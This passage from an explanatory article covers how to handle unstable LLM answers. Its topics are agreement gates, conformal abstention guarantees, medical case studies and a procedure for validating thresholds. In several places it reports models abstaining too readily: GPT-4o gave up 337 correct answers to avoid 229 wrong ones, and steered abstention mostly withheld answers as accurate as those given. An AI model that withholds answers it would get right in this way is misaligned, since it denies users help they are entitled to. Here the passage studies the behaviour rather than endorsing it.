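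Two other signals also failed. The average entropy of the tokens in a response mostly measured how predictable the prose was, because the answer is only one of about 600 tokens. The probability of the answer token itself was nearly always extreme, apparently because the reasoning before it had already settled the answer. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The answer token's probability helped slightly to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but not to choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

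Bahuguna has no explanation for why the agreement gate failed, and suggests that a better gate probably needs a signal from outside the model's samples. The gate's only action was also weak, because drawing more answers from the same model can't help when the most probable answer is wrong. Sending the same questions to a reliable expert would have been a different test.

### Leaving the decision to the model

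A developer can tell a model to abstain when it is unsure instead of measuring disagreement. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option in a single pass, before the model could abstain.

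GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 434 questions and got 300 right. Abstaining lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt encouraged abstention by falsely stating that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o's earlier confidence was a much better predictor of abstention than question difficulty was.

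To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal state. They derived the pattern from the difference between Gemma 3 27B's confident and unconfident answers. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between abstaining and answering, and about a quarter from a change in how the model used its confidence.

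Confidence drove the decision to answer or abstain, but it predicted accuracy poorly in this model. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Most of the extra abstentions therefore withheld answers that were about as accurate as the others.

Models also apply stated thresholds loosely. Kumaran and colleagues told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a given percentage. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers reworded it. A developer who has calculated a threshold from the costs should therefore apply it in software, to a score measured outside the model's reply, instead of writing it into the prompt.

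### Conformal abstention

A threshold that worked on past questions may fail on new ones. Conformal abstention is a way to choose it with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score an answer by how many other samples match it, and abstain if the score is too low. To set the threshold they use a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known answers. For n such questions and a target α, they choose the lowest threshold at which:

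(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the chance that the next question also produces an error. The 500 invented questions from the earlier conversion table show how it works.

| Lowest agreement rate accepted | Answered | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 501 | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 24 | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 50 | 10.2% | 16.7% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 92 | 18.6% | 23.0% |
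| Any | 500 | 161 | 32.3% | 32.2% |

With a target of 12%, the system accepts answers with agreement rates of 0.8 or higher. It is guaranteed to give wrong answers to at most 12% of all questions, including those on which it abstains. Of the calibration questions it answered, it got 16.7% wrong, which is the more relevant error rate for someone who has just received an answer. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

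The error rate among accepted answers is harder to control. The standard proof relies on the fact that a stricter threshold never increases the number of wrong answers given. But a stricter threshold can increase the error rate among the remaining answers if it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so the standard guarantee doesn't carry over, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. Its method controls this error rate only in the limit of a large calibration set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a correction for finite sets, with a guarantee that also holds on average.

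*COIN* (2025) instead calculates an upper limit on the error rate that holds with high probability. In the table, 24 of the 200 unanimous answers (12%) were wrong, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is about 16.5%. That limit is valid for a threshold fixed in advance. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that ordinary intervals no longer give a guarantee when the threshold was picked as the best of many. Allowing for four candidate thresholds raises the limit to about 18%.

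Sometimes no threshold meets the target. In the table, even unanimous answers are wrong 12% of the time, so no threshold can bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 5%. In that case, *SCOPE* (2026), a method for models that judge other models' answers, abstains on everything. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such minimum error rates in practice. They tuned thresholds for four small models to strict targets on one set of questions. In the example they highlight, a Mistral model on biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target when they used entropy alone. Adding a probe of the model's internal state lowered the minimum error rate, but helped less on the hardest question set.

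All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. The assumption fails if a system calibrated on trivia receives legal questions, or if users send it only the questions they couldn't answer themselves. A guarantee for the average question also doesn't limit the error rate for each type of question, so a system can meet a 5% error target overall and still be wrong on 30% of questions about rare diseases. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) advises against quoting such guarantees without their assumptions.

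A change to the system has the same effect as a change in the questions. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states that its guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating answers to selecting them. Updating the model or the grouping program therefore voids the guarantee. Wrong labels also undermine it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues inspected 100 long answers by hand and found that a standard word-overlap measure had misjudged 45 of them.

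### Tests on medical cases

Some of the more realistic tests come from medicine, though they use past cases and don't measure patient outcomes. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers kept only the questions whose answers had low entropy.

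| Model | Accuracy on all 706 | Questions kept | Accuracy on those | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 | 76.3% | 110 | 262 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 | 68.3% | 46 | 161 |

(The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but its separate results for the two image collections add up to 68.3%, which also matches its reported gain of 13.5 points.)

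The filter withheld many more wrong answers than right ones. But nearly a quarter of the answers GPT-4o kept were wrong, far too many to use without checking them.

Much of the improvement came from avoiding one type of question. In the larger collection, 125 of the 500 questions asked what was abnormal in the image, and GPT-4o got only 13.6% of these right. The filter kept 11 of them. Overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.0%, but the change in the mix of questions alone would have raised it to about 73%. Refusing all abnormality questions would have given 74% accuracy on the remaining 375, without any sampling. Developers should therefore compare a disagreement filter with simple rules like this one. For GPT-4.1, the filter kept 31 abnormality questions, and the model got 9.7% of those right, compared with 12.8% of all 125.

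*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 real cases that a hospital's cancer specialists had discussed as a group. Each model chose a treatment for each case four times, in separate sessions with account memory turned off. Repeat answers differed from the model's first recommendation 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between.

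The models' first answers matched the specialists' decision in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases. Their most common answers matched in 66.3% to 74.5%, excluding the five to ten cases per model in which no answer was most common. Chemotherapy was the decision in 77 of the 107 cases, so a system that always recommended it would have matched 72.0%, only one case fewer than the best first-answer score. Agreement with the specialists was lower for surgery, where a second opinion could matter most.

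In 17 cases, all four models disagreed with the specialists. This was more likely when the specialists had been less sure, although the estimate is very imprecise. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* found a similar pattern when models rated how ill patients were before surgery. The models mostly gave the same ratings when asked again, and they differed from clinicians mainly on cases where clinicians also differed from each other. Repeating the question would not have flagged these cases as matters of judgement, because the models' answers were stable.

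### What to do with an unstable answer

Drawing more samples is the easiest response, and it gives a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer. It suits questions that a model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested small models on maths and found that voting turned a correct first answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions. A gate that used signals from the first answer skipped between 45% and 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy, though the 98% figure is uncertain. Like Bahuguna's agreement gate, it saved computation more than it prevented errors.

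A stronger model can supply knowledge that the first one lacks. Before relying on it, a developer should measure its accuracy on the unstable questions. Asking a different model can also reveal disagreements that asking the same model repeatedly would miss. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, five models each gave the same recommendation in all three runs on 85% to 100% of cases, but pairs of models agreed only 79% of the time. Such disagreement on ethical questions is a reason to involve a person, though it doesn't show which model is wrong.

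Retrieval helps if the search finds the answer. Tran's searches fixed only about a quarter of persistent errors, and irrelevant passages made models abandon right answers. By the formula for imperfect checks, a search that corrected 25% of wrong answers and spoiled 22% of right ones would do more harm than good unless the answer was at least 47% likely to be wrong, even if the search took no time or money. This makes retrieval a better response to unstable answers than to stable ones, unless another step confirms that the passage contains the answer.

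Tools that compute or test an answer are the best option where they exist. A short program can calculate the 50th digit of pi, and its mistakes don't depend on what the model remembers. Such a check takes almost no compute and rarely replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the threshold in the decision rule is close to zero, and the system should run the check on every answer, including unanimous ones. Tools can still fail when the question has to be translated for them. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but a model first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean's notation. If that translation is wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different statement.

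Human reviewers are usually the most expensive checkers, so choosing which answers to send them matters most. They also make mistakes, as the fingerprint examiners did, and seeing the model's answer first may bias them towards it. A reviewer who answers before seeing it gives a more independent opinion. Where experts disagree, a single reviewer may only replace the model's judgement with their own.

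### Validating a threshold

The figures in this section differ so much between models and tasks that a threshold from one study is no use elsewhere. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.5% of the time for Arana and colleagues, while Qwen's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong almost half the time. A developer can set and test a threshold locally as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from those that real users ask, and have people establish the right answers without seeing how often the model agreed with itself. Record the type of each question.
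2. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, number of samples and grouping method. Estimate what an error and a check cost, and how often the check itself is wrong.
3. Split the questions at random into two parts. On one part, calculate the error rate at each level of agreement and choose the threshold that gives the lowest total cost. Compare it with checking everything, checking nothing, and simple rules based on the type of question.
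4. Apply the chosen threshold once to the other part. Report coverage, the error rate among accepted answers and its upper limit, overall and for each important type of question.
5. After launch, keep checking a random sample of the unanimous answers.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the model or the rest of the system, and whenever users start to ask different kinds of questions.

The test in step 4 needs more questions than one might expect. If answers to 150 of 250 test questions pass the threshold and 9 of those answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, but the 95% upper limit is about 10%. A developer who needs an error rate below 8% would therefore have to label more questions. Trying another threshold on the same test questions would invalidate the limit.

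Step 5 is necessary because a system that checks only unstable answers misses its stable mistakes. Its records would show errors being corrected regularly but none among the unanimous answers, because nobody checked those. If an audit of 100 unanimous answers finds no errors, their error rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers with no errors.

Repeating the test after an update takes less work than running it the first time, because the right answers to most questions stay the same. The developer has to draw and grade new samples, then check whether the old threshold still meets the target. If it doesn't, the developer needs a fresh set of test questions to choose a new one.
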